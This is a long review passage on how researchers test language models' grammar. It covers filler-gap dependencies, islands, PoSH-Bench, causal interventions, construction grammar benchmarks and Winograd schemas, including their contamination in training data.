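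The interaction is still useful. "Cheese" may be more probable than "today" simply because objects are so common after "bought", and the interaction removes this kind of difference. A large interaction is good evidence that a filler changes the model's predictions, but not that the change is big enough to make the right sentence more probable, so both measures are worth reporting.

The interaction can also hide a failure in one of its two halves. Howitt and colleagues tested the English LSTM that Gulordava's team had built, and a statistical test of the combined effects suggested that it had learned about islands in clefts. But when they analyzed sentences with and without gaps separately, only the sentences with gaps supported this conclusion. In those without gaps, "the cheese" was more surprising in the grammatical "It is apparent that Mary bought the bag that held the cheese" than in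 the ungrammatical version with "these snacks" instead of "apparent".

The wording may have contributed, because mentioning snacks could make "cheese" more likely regardless of the grammar. But the LSTM showed the expected pattern in ordinary clefts, which contain the same fillers, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Learning from one construction and using it in another

Howitt and colleagues then tested directly whether learning carries over between constructions. Before extra training, the LSTM had the right interaction in ordinary embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, but not in topicalization. They retrained it on its original text, about three million sentences from Wikipedia, plus 864 simple sentences based on the cleft template. Half of these 864 were clefts with a gap, and half were similar sentences without one ("It is apparent that Mary bought cheese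 today").

The model still failed on topicalization. It handled islands in clefts better, although in sentences without gaps it still assigned higher surprisal to the grammatical version. It got worse on tough-movement, where a filler now affected its prediction of a gap inside an island about as much as in an ordinary clause. A model with one rule for all these constructions should not get worse at one after seeing correct examples of another. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the model learned each construction separately, from its surface form.

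The failure on topicalization is weaker evidence against a shared rule than it seems. A second experiment instead added 864 sentences based on the topicalization template, and the model still didn't learn the full dependency. It learned to predict a gap after a filler, but it still assigned lower surprisal to "the cheese" in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese". Since even direct examples weren't enough, the failure of clefts to help is little evidence about whether the constructions share a rule. The model already passed the basic test on the other constructions, so there was little room for improvement there.

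### PoSH-Bench by subcategory

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoSH-Bench, which covers islands and three other phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. The benchmark has nine subcategories of 500 minimal pairs each. The researchers trained small models on text similar in amount and kind to what children encounter, including transcribed speech, subtitles and simple stories. Their baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it.

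The table gives accuracy for the 5-gram model and a Transformer, both trained on 100 million words, and for the original GPT-2, which has the same design as the Transformer but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Subcategory | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | Transformer | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct island | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 80.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
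| "Whether" and "who" islands | What did the girl see that he likes? / What did the girl see whether he likes? | 75.0 | 84.9 | 93.2 |
| Relative-clause island | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? / What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 36.2 | 65.4 | 94.8 |
| Question, subject relative | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 47.2 | 57.7 | 79.6 |
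| Question, object relative | Will the man who the boy did see leave? / Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 62.2 | 47.9 | 81.0 |
| Question, reduced relative | Can the man the boy did see explain? / Did the man the boy see can explain? | 63.0 | 50.0 | 75.4 |
| Reflexive, nearby subject | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 37.0 | 91.1 | 95.6 |
| Reflexive, complex subject | The boy said the girl's dad likes himself / herself | 49.8 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
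| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 73.6 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

The Transformer scored 84.9% on "whether" and "who" islands and 65.4% on relative-clause islands, but the lower score is stronger evidence of a rule about islands. The 5-gram model scored between 67% and 100% on the "whether" and "who" pairs, depending on its training text, so familiar word sequences can account for much of a high score there. On relative-clause islands, short sequences favoured the wrong sentence, and the Transformer beat the 5-gram baseline by 29 points. GPT-2, trained on much more text, reached 94.8%.

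Category averages hide these differences. Yang and colleagues trained a Transformer on only 10 million words of text, from which they had removed the sentences that most directly teach question formation and reflexives. It averaged 68% on islands, but its scores on the three kinds of island were 94%, 74% and 37%. They report that it still scored above chance in all four categories, but its average of 52.8% on reflexives combined scores of 61.0% and 44.6%.

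The reflexive scores in the table resemble those of a model that matches the pronoun to the nearest noun. This shortcut works for "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The girl's dad likes himself". It fails when a relative clause puts another noun next to the verb, as in "The man who met the girl likes himself". PoSH-Bench uses both possessives and relative clauses in its complex-subject pairs. If the two are equally common, the shortcut would score about 50% on those pairs, not far from the Transformer's 55.1% and GPT-2's 59.4%. Separate scores for the two templates would show whether the models rely on this shortcut.

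The question pairs test which auxiliary verb moves to the front. The syntactic rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, while the shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. More child-oriented text didn't help the Transformer on these pairs, and the 5-gram model beat it on two of the three subcategories.

GPT-2's low score on "wanna" probably has more to do with how unfamiliar the word is. GPT-2 was trained mainly on written text, where "wanna" is rare, while the small Transformer was trained on a lot of speech. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is unacceptable because "who" would have to be the subject of "laugh", with its gap between "want" and "to", and speakers don't contract "want to" across such a gap. But a model could also reject the sentence because "who" and "laugh" rarely occur together in this way.

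OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored at least 91.6% in every subcategory when Yang and colleagues asked it which sentence was grammatical. This is a different test from comparing probabilities, but the result suggests that most of the answer key is correct and that the strongest models don't share the small models' weaknesses.

### Changing one value inside the model

Scores like these can't show whether a model handles questions and clefts with the same mechanism or with separate ones that happen to work equally well. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for a shared mechanism in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. Their method, distributed alignment search, changes a small part of the model's internal state and checks whether its prediction changes as expected. It works like this:

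1. Take two sentences that differ only in whether they contain a filler. After "I know who the man liked", the model should expect a full stop. After "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him".
2. Run the model on both and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the same word and the same layer.
3. Use many such pairs to find a single direction in the space of possible states that carries the difference. The model itself stays unchanged during this search.
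4. Run the model on the "that" sentence again, but replace its value along this direction with the value from the "who" sentence. Leave everything else alone.
5. Check whether the model now expects a full stop. Then try the same direction on new sentences and on other constructions.

If b is the state for the "that" sentence, s is the state for the "who" sentence and a is the direction (a vector of length 1), the replacement is

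new state = b + [(s − b) · a] a

For example, suppose a state had only two numbers, with b = (3, 1) and s = (5, 4), and the direction was a = (0, 1). The new state would be (3, 4). Its second number comes from the "who" sentence, and its first doesn't change.

The researchers measure the effect by how far the odds shift. If "him" goes from four times as likely as a full stop before the change to a quarter as likely after it, the odds shift by a factor of 16. The score is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 2.8.

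If changing a value in the model's state changes its prediction, that part of the state can influence the output. This is stronger evidence than finding only that the state contains information about fillers.

### A partly shared mechanism

Boguraev and colleagues studied Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization. In one experiment, they learned the direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on either of two controls, at every word position tested.

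One control tested subject-verb agreement. The other used ordinary sentences with verbs that either take an object or don't, so the model chose between the same continuations ("." or "him") without a filler. The direction had much less effect on these sentences, so it wasn't just a general switch between expecting an object and expecting the end of a sentence.

But the transfer also depended on things that the usual rule ignores, such as the animacy of the fillers. Even within a single construction, it was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (for example, "who" in both sentences) than when one sentence had "who" and the other "what".

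A construction's frequency also seemed to matter. Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, and directions learned on common ones tended to transfer slightly better. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. This is plausible but not established, since there were only seven constructions and two of them, relative clauses and topicalization, didn't fit the trend.

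The mechanism also transferred poorly across clauses, although a filler-gap rule has to work over any number of them. A direction learned from sentences like "I know who the man liked" lost much of its effect at the first verb of longer sentences like "I know who the boy said that the man liked", and regained only part of it by the second verb.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Howitt and colleagues. They tested whether training an LSTM on a few hundred examples of one construction would improve its performance on another, whereas the Pythia experiment tested for shared mechanisms in larger models that had already learned from far more text. A model could also develop separate mechanisms for each construction at first and a shared one later.

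### Smaller training sets

Desai and Nair tested this possibility with a version of GPT-2 trained on about 100 million words of mostly child-oriented text. They applied the same method to questions and topicalization at 19 points in training. On the logarithmic scale above, the typical effect was about 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after ten million. It passed 8, which they consider strong, only after about 50 million.

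After 100 million tokens, a direction learned from questions scored 10.6 on other questions and 6.2 on topicalization. One learned from topicalization scored 9.8 on topicalization and 7.8 on questions. The two constructions therefore partly shared a mechanism, but each direction worked best on the construction it was learned from. Matching animacy helped here too.

Desai and Nair expected more transfer from common questions to rare topicalization than the reverse, but found the opposite. The difference disappeared with further training, so it probably doesn't reflect a lasting property of the two constructions. They emphasize that the model needed far more text than children, who seem sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months. That bears on how people learn language, but the more relevant finding for interpreting a benchmark score is that even a small model developed some sharing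 between constructions that look different.

### Islands that block by degrees

Neither study tested islands, the structures where English doesn't allow a gap, so a model could have the shared mechanism and still use it there. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) addressed this in *Causal Drawbridges*, using pairs of verb phrases joined by "and". People dislike "I know what she hates art and loves __" but usually accept "I know what she looked down and saw __". Many other pairs fall in between.

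They took 33 such phrases that people had rated from 1 to 7 and calculated the surprisal interaction for each in 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlation between the interaction and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across the models. A rule that banned every gap in one half of a joined phrase would not produce this pattern. It would also be unfair to expect no interaction in any of these sentences, since people accept some of them.

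Boguraev and Mahowald then learned a direction in the internal activations of three of the models from ordinary embedded questions and applied it to the joined phrases. It had more effect on the phrases where the model predicted a gap more strongly. This suggests that the models use their usual filler-gap mechanism in these sentences and that the wording can partly block it.

The cause of the blocking is less clear. The researchers found another direction that separated acceptable from unacceptable phrases and tracked the intermediate ones. But a simple classifier given only the average meaning of the words in the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 of the clearest cases. The researchers acknowledge that the direction may reflect surface properties, such as whether the first verb takes an object, rather than the structure of the sentence.

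### Probes that find syntax but don't predict scores

Another way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a sentence's grammatical structure, such as which noun is the object of which verb, from the model's internal states. If models use this structure to judge sentences, one might expect models with better probe results to do better on grammar tests.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this with three kinds of probe on 32 models of up to eight billion parameters. None of the probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy, and the most successful explained about 5% of the variation between models. None predicted accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms or on subject-verb agreement either.

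Two of the probes predicted whether models matched reflexive pronouns to the right noun. But a control probe, trained to recover word meanings rather than structure, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so any such isolated correlation may be a coincidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined individual sentences from four difficult paradigms, two on filler-gap dependencies and two on agreement. For each minimal pair, they checked whether the probe found the crucial link in the acceptable sentence, such as the one between a verb and its object, and whether the model preferred that sentence. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would match about as often. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, they would match on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 =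 52% of pairs.

The comparison between the 32 models has less power than one might expect from so many, because their overall BLiMP scores were close together, at roughly 78% to 86%. The sentence-level result doesn't have this problem. It fits the view that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use for the task, or doesn't use in that form. Good probe results therefore can't replace a test of the model's judgements or an intervention that changes them.

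### One uneven rule or several partial ones

One of two plausible interpretations of the intervention results is that the models have learned a real abstraction and apply it unevenly. A direction learned from six constructions works on a seventh, and the strength of the filler-gap mechanism in joined phrases varies in much the same way as human judgements. Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's filler-gap behaviour may be just as fuzzy, in which case imperfect transfer wouldn't be a reason to deny that a model has a rule.

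The other interpretation is that the models have several partial generalisations that overlap when constructions share words or word order. This more easily explains why changing "who" to "what" weakens transfer within a single construction, and why training on clefts made the LSTM worse at tough-movement.

The transfer to new constructions is evidence against Pythia having learned a wholly separate pattern for each. But the weak transfer across clauses is hard to reconcile with a single general rule, since such a rule should link fillers to distant gaps. These models seem instead to have learned partial generalisations that overlap substantially.

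That may not hold for stronger models. If more training turns partial generalisations into one rule, the effects of animacy and clause boundaries should shrink as models improve. Boguraev and colleagues saw similar results at all three Pythia sizes, but even the largest has only 6.9 billion parameters.

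## Grammatical constructions that look like more common ones

Researchers used the filler-gap tests to look for one rule behind sentences that look different. Other tests use sentences that look alike but differ in meaning, to find out whether a model understands a pattern or only recognizes it. A model that has learned only the more common pattern will misread the other one.

### Patterns with meanings of their own

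Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories in which the basic unit of language is the construction, a pairing of a form with a meaning. In "He hammered the metal flat", the meaning "cause to become" comes from the pattern of subject, verb, object and adjective, which linguists call the resultative, and not from any single word. Speakers easily extend the pattern to less usual verbs, as in "I brushed my hair smooth".

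"I bought the apples fresh" has the same form as a resultative, in which the action causes the state the adjective describes, but buying the apples didn't make them fresh. The sentence is a depictive, in which the adjective describes the object's state during the action. A reader has to work out from the words which construction it is. A model that always gave this form its more familiar, resultative meaning would interpret resultatives correctly, even ones it had never seen, but get depictives wrong.

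Another rare pattern is "a beautiful five days", which linguists call AANN, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. Normally "a" needs a singular noun, and the number comes before the adjective ("five beautiful days"). Here the five days count as a single unit. Because the pattern is so rare, it is a good test of whether models can learn a pattern from more common, related ones.

### The same form with another meaning

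*Right for the Wrong Reasons* uses natural language inference to test for shortcuts, and *Beyond Memorization* uses the same task to test constructions. Its 435 items pair sentences from real texts, each containing one of eight constructions, with hypotheses written from a template for that construction. For example, "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat" contradicts "He hammered the metal flat".

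Another 99 items cover five of these constructions, using sentences with the same form but a different meaning. For example, "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" entails that the scholars were alive before the burial, and contradicts "Burying caused the scholars to become alive". The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

| | Well-established constructions | Same form, different meaning |
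|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 90% | 46% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

With 99 items, the standard error for GPT-4o's 58% is about 5 points, so chance can't explain a fall of 30 points, though it could explain the 12-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. Putting three examples of the well-established constructions in the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on those constructions from 74% to 91%, but its accuracy on the other set stayed about the same (52% and 50%).

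Some errors are what we would expect if a model read depictives as resultatives. For example, GPT-4o answered that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them".

Some errors may have another cause, though. A model that answers "neutral" to the sentence about the scholars becoming alive gets the item wrong without applying the resultative meaning. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" in HANS because the difference between them was often unclear. Counting each type of wrong answer separately would show how often the models chose the more familiar meaning.

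The human figures show how often the researchers agreed with each other's labels, and people without training in linguistics might do worse. The researchers did not measure how rare the constructions in the smaller set are, and the set includes sentences as ordinary as "I use a mouse with my left hand". The researchers argue that these constructions are harder because they lack a typical verb, such as "make" for the resultative. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish it.

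### Training on the well-established constructions

If the models only needed more practice with this kind of question, training should help. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, checked this with ConTest-NLI, a dataset of 32,000 machine-generated inference items on the same eight constructions. They trained two small models on part of this dataset, then tested them on the two sets of items from *Beyond Memorization*.

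| | Constructions in the training data | Same form, not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 66% | 33% → 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% → 63% | 36% → 37% |

Both models improved clearly on the constructions they had trained on. They stayed close to chance (33%) on the others, where Llama's six-point gain amounts to about six items.

Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models are fundamentally limited in abstracting meaning. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because the training data covered resultatives but not depictives and so didn't show the models that the form has two meanings. BERT made similar mistakes when its additional training data showed only one of the two possible answers for passives. The ConTest-NLI items may also have been too easy to teach the models much. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and found that the entailed hypothesis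 sometimes nearly repeated the premise, and the contradictory one often just replaced a word with its opposite. A better experiment would train models on both resultatives and depictives, then test them on new verbs and adjectives.

### Learning the form before the meaning

A model can also know the form of a construction without knowing what it means. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift, but anyone who knows about rocks would expect that anyway. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, separated the two sources of knowledge by comparing "let alone" with "or". They counted a model as correct if "let alone" increased its preference for the right continuation:

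[S(harder) − S(easier)] after "let alone" > [S(harder) − S(easier)] after "or"

Here S(harder) is the surprisal of "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one", and S(easier) is the surprisal of the same sentence with "easier" in place of "harder".

They tested 36 models on this construction and three similar ones, such as "much less". Even very small models did well on tests of form, for example by rejecting "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which lacks the required negation. On tests of meaning, nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance, though a few of about that size scored above 90%. None of the models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears succeeded on the tests of meaning.

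During Pythia 12B's training, accuracy on BLiMP levelled off well before accuracy on these meanings rose above chance. The finished model also understood, though less well, sentences that conflict with world knowledge, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". A high BLiMP score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands constructions like these.

In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) found a similar delay with nine constructions. When they replaced the content words in four of them with invented ones, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell to slightly above chance, so much of its success with real words probably depended on knowing those words. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly with real words, but a version of GPT-5 had written the test sentences, which may have helped it.

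### Extending patterns to invented words

Speakers who know a construction can use it with new words, but they also avoid some combinations that would make sense. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities with invented words.

Coercion is the reinterpretation of a word to fit its context. In "I drank the bottle", "the bottle" means its contents. Researchers introduced one invented noun as a container ("He corked the glempkit again") and another as a substance. Models then had to choose the more natural ending, "Then he sipped the glempkit" or "Then he chipped the tropmir". Two people chose the ending in which the container stands for its contents 94% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%, but four of the other five models scored between 49% and 60%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing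 when the test has 60 items. The evidence that models extend this pattern to new words therefore comes mainly from larger models.

Preemption is the inference that a phrase is unacceptable because speakers consistently use another one where it would have fitted. English speakers say "the cat that is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. Several other adjectives that begin with "a-", such as "afraid", behave the same way. In an experiment from 2011, people partly extended this restriction to invented adjectives. Bonial and colleagues gave models similar choices, such as "the asneld cat" or "the cat that was asneld". The table shows how often people and models put the adjective before the noun. (The people produced their own sentences, so the gaps between columns are more comparable than the percentages themselves.)

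| | Real a-adjectives | Real synonyms | Invented a-adjectives | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |

The models avoided the same phrases as people when the words were real, but the restriction nearly disappeared with invented words. The paper describes GPT-5.4 as clearly preferring the opposite of what people do, but the difference between 75% and 65% is only four items out of 40. This result is better evidence that the model had no restriction at all. Yet the leading models were almost always right when the researchers asked directly which class an invented adjective belonged to, so they could recognize the class without applying its restriction.

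The failure was less complete for verbs. People say "Sarah pulled the box to her sister" rather than "Sarah pulled her sister the box", but both orders are fine with "gave". With invented verbs, GPT-4o-mini put the recipient before the object for 35% of the giving verbs and 12.5% of the pulling verbs. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The meaning of a verb may be a more useful clue than the first letter of an adjective.

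These experiments don't show how models learn to avoid ungrammatical phrases made of real words. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) investigated this in small models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. The models correctly gave "Tommy laughed Mary" a lower probability than "Tommy made Mary laugh". If they had learned this through preemption, removing sentences like "She made me laugh" from the training text should raise the probability of "Tommy laughed Mary" more than removing the same number of other sentences with "laugh".

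The opposite happened. The models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as evidence in favour of "laughed me", perhaps because other verbs allow both patterns ("She boiled the water", "She got the water to boil"). Wang and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction only when they removed sentences like "made me laugh" for all verbs, and it was weak. Some verbs had few such sentences to remove. For example, they made up only 15 of the 724 uses of "smile". But the result fits the finding that models avoid familiar errors without extending the restriction to new words.

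### Learning "a beautiful five days" without seeing it

Common patterns can also help a model learn a rare one. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small Transformers on 100 million words of text. They found 2,448 examples of AANN in that text, about one in every 5,000 sentences, and trained new models on the same text with those sentences removed.

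Each test item compares a phrase like "a beautiful five days" with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". To stop common words from deciding the outcome, the researchers scored each phrase by

score = [log P(phrase in the model) − log P(phrase from word frequencies alone)] / length

The model has to score the correct phrase above all four others. Guessing on each comparison would succeed (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

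Transformers trained on text that included AANN sentences got about 70% of items right, and those trained without them still got 47%. Models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it scored 0%, even when their training text included AANN sentences. None of the test phrases occurred in the training text, so the Transformers could not have memorized them.

In another version of the text, Misra and Mahowald rearranged every AANN phrase into an impossible order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored higher on the real order (about 43%) than on the impossible one (37%), even though they had seen only the impossible one. Something else in the text must have led them to favour the real order.

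To find out which other patterns the model relied on, the researchers removed several from its training text. The real AANN phrases became less likely when the text no longer contained phrases like "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which also treat a plural as a unit. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look more like AANN.

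Part of the learning was more superficial. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and evening out these frequencies also made AANN phrases less likely. This difference in frequency alone would favour "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". But it wouldn't count against "a beautiful days", and the models based on short word sequences scored 0% despite having access to the same frequencies.

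The 47% is therefore good evidence that the models generalise the construction's form beyond stored phrases, but the experiment didn't test whether they understood it. That may be why the result is much more encouraging than the one for depictives. The relatives of AANN share the properties that make it acceptable, whereas the resultative has the same form as the depictive but suggests the wrong meaning.

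### Constructions that exist only for the model

All these tests start from constructions that linguists already know. Dunn and Eida (2025) point out in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* that such tests can't detect patterns that a model wrongly treats as constructions. They imagine a language with 10,000 constructions and a model that has learned 9,000 of them. The tests couldn't show whether the model had also learned 20,000 that don't exist.

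| | Real constructions learned | False constructions learned | Accuracy on known constructions | Share of the model's constructions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,000 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Model B | 9,000 | 20,000 | 90% | 31% |

The test items come only from the 10,000 real constructions, so the number of false ones can't affect the score.

Dunn and Eida looked for false constructions by collecting 100 sentences of each of five ordinary types, such as passives. They repeatedly gave GPT-4 six sentences of one type and asked which three belonged to a construction with a made-up name, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". They report that GPT-4 grouped the same sentences together 90% to 95% of the time, regardless of the name or example in the prompt, and conclude that it had hallucinated a distinction.

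That figure needs a comparison with random sorting. Each prompt has six sentences, which form 15 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so a given pair appears 0.3 times on average across the 100 prompts behind each percentage. Most pairs that appear do so only once, so they can't be sorted inconsistently. If the percentages include those pairs, random sorting would also score above 90%.

In a second experiment, they used an algorithm to split each type into two groups according to Pythia 1.4B's internal states. A simple classifier could then tell the groups apart almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because it used the same internal states that had defined the groups. The experiment supports their warning that this kind of test can confirm a distinction that doesn't exist, but it is weak evidence that Pythia had learned false constructions.

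A stricter test would require the supposed construction to affect how the model interprets a sentence. Dunn and Eida note that in earlier work that combined sorting with an inference task, the false constructions would have passed only the sorting part.

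## Winograd schemas: published test items and their paraphrases

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, and that word changes what a pronoun refers to. As with resultatives and depictives, the two sentences share a form, and only the words show which meaning applies. The best-known schemas have been on the web for over a decade, so a model may have been trained on them.

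### The trophy and the suitcase

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows either noun in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers to work out what the pronoun refers to. Linguists call this task pronoun resolution.

The name comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in a 1972 thesis. Hector Levesque later proposed such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, and a 2012 paper that Levesque wrote with Davis and Morgenstern sets three conditions for them:

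- The answer must be obvious to a human reader.
- Selectional restrictions, the limits on what a word can sensibly describe, must not give it away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
- Statistics about which words occur together must not give it away either, so a web search shouldn't help. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

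The two sentences of a schema are nearly identical, but the pronoun refers to a different noun in each. A clue that is the same in both, such as which noun is nearest to the pronoun, is therefore right for one sentence and wrong for the other. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that the nearest-noun heuristic scores exactly 50% on average as a result. Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the most widely used version of the test, WSC273, has only 273 sentences.

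### From near chance to 90%

In the only competition, held in 2016, the best system got 58% of 60 pronoun problems right. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, then tried ordinary language models. They put each noun in place of the pronoun and compared the results in two ways:

full score = P(the whole sentence with the noun filled in)

partial score = P(the words after the noun | everything up to and including the noun)

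"A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning" (Trinh and Le, 2018) tests language models on Winograd schemas by replacing the pronoun with each candidate noun and comparing probabilities. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the full score compares the probabilities of the two complete sentences, while the partial score compares only the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase". The partial score usually worked better. On WSC273, one of the paper's LSTMs scored 56.4% with the partial score and 53.8% with the full score, and a combination of 14 models reached 63.7%.

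A system built on BERT answered 72.5% of Winograd schemas correctly in May 2019. That November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1% for RoBERTa after training on about 40,000 similar problems. People had scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another.

Kocijan and his co-authors, who include two of the Challenge's creators, don't accept success on the schemas as proof of common sense. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine would need the same knowledge as people to resolve these pronouns. Someone who knows why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase can also use that knowledge to follow a story about packing or to load a van, but the test doesn't measure this ability. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for the choice.

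For a linguistic benchmark, the narrower question is whether the models worked out what the pronoun referred to from the meaning of the sentence or from word associations. An earlier study had found 37 sentences in WSC273 that a model could solve by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to "get it repaired", which people say more often of roofs than of trees. But a model that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%.

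### Scoring both twins together

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences in a twin pair right. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so a score of 40% on pairs is well above chance, although it would be below chance on single sentences.

The two scores together also show how a model fails. If A is the share of single sentences it gets right and B the share of pairs it gets entirely right, then

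exactly one twin right = 2 × (A − B)

neither twin right = 1 − 2A + B

A model that got exactly one sentence of a twin pair right gave the same answer to both, so the changed word did not change its choice. The table applies this reasoning to some of the published results.

| | Single sentences right | Both twins right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guesses | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
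| Same answer to both twins | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on similar items, WSC273 | 89.7% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on similar items, WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 26.1% | 15.5% |
| ALBERT, no such training, WinoGrande | 58.7% | 20.8% | 75.7% | 3.5% |

RoBERTa's score on WSC273 falls by ten points under the stricter rule, but the drop is not evidence of a shortcut, because independent errors at the same rate would give 0.897² = 80.5%. The failed pairs are more informative, since in each one RoBERTa chose the same noun for both sentences and so got one right and one wrong.

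ALBERT, a relative of BERT, had no training on Winograd-style problems. Elazar and colleagues filled in the right noun and hid the deciding word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" after "because the trophy is too". All the models tested this way scored below 25% on WinoGrande pairs, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models performed randomly.

ALBERT's answers don't look like guesses, though. It chose the same word for both twins in three quarters of the pairs, perhaps because that word was more common. When its choice changed with the noun, it got both twins right six times as often as it got both wrong, whereas guessing would make the two outcomes equally common. It seems to have had a strong bias toward certain words and some knowledge that was usually too weak to overcome that bias.

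### Deleting the information needed for the answer

Elazar and his co-authors also tested the trained RoBERTa on sentences with parts removed. One version deleted both nouns ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and the other kept only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). The model still had to choose between the two nouns. If it answered more than 25% of pairs correctly, that would suggest that the benchmark contains unintended clues.

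| Pairs with both twins right | Complete sentences | Nouns deleted | Pronoun part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| WSC273 without the 37 associative sentences | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

The version with the nouns deleted is a doubtful control, because someone offered "trophy" and "suitcase" as answers could still work out which one goes into the other. The shorter version is a better control, and it suggests that WSC273 does contain some clues. But when the associative sentences were removed, RoBERTa fell to chance on the fragments while its score on complete sentences hardly changed. Associations between the nouns and the end of the sentence therefore explain little of RoBERTa's 79% score.

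These controls are less useful against memorization. RoBERTa answered both twins of the trophy schema correctly even in the damaged versions, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that its training text included this famous example.

### Copies of the test in training data

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 58.2% of WSC273 in RedPajama, 32.2% in The Pile, 30.4% in OSCAR and 29.3% in C4, which are all large collections of text for training language models.

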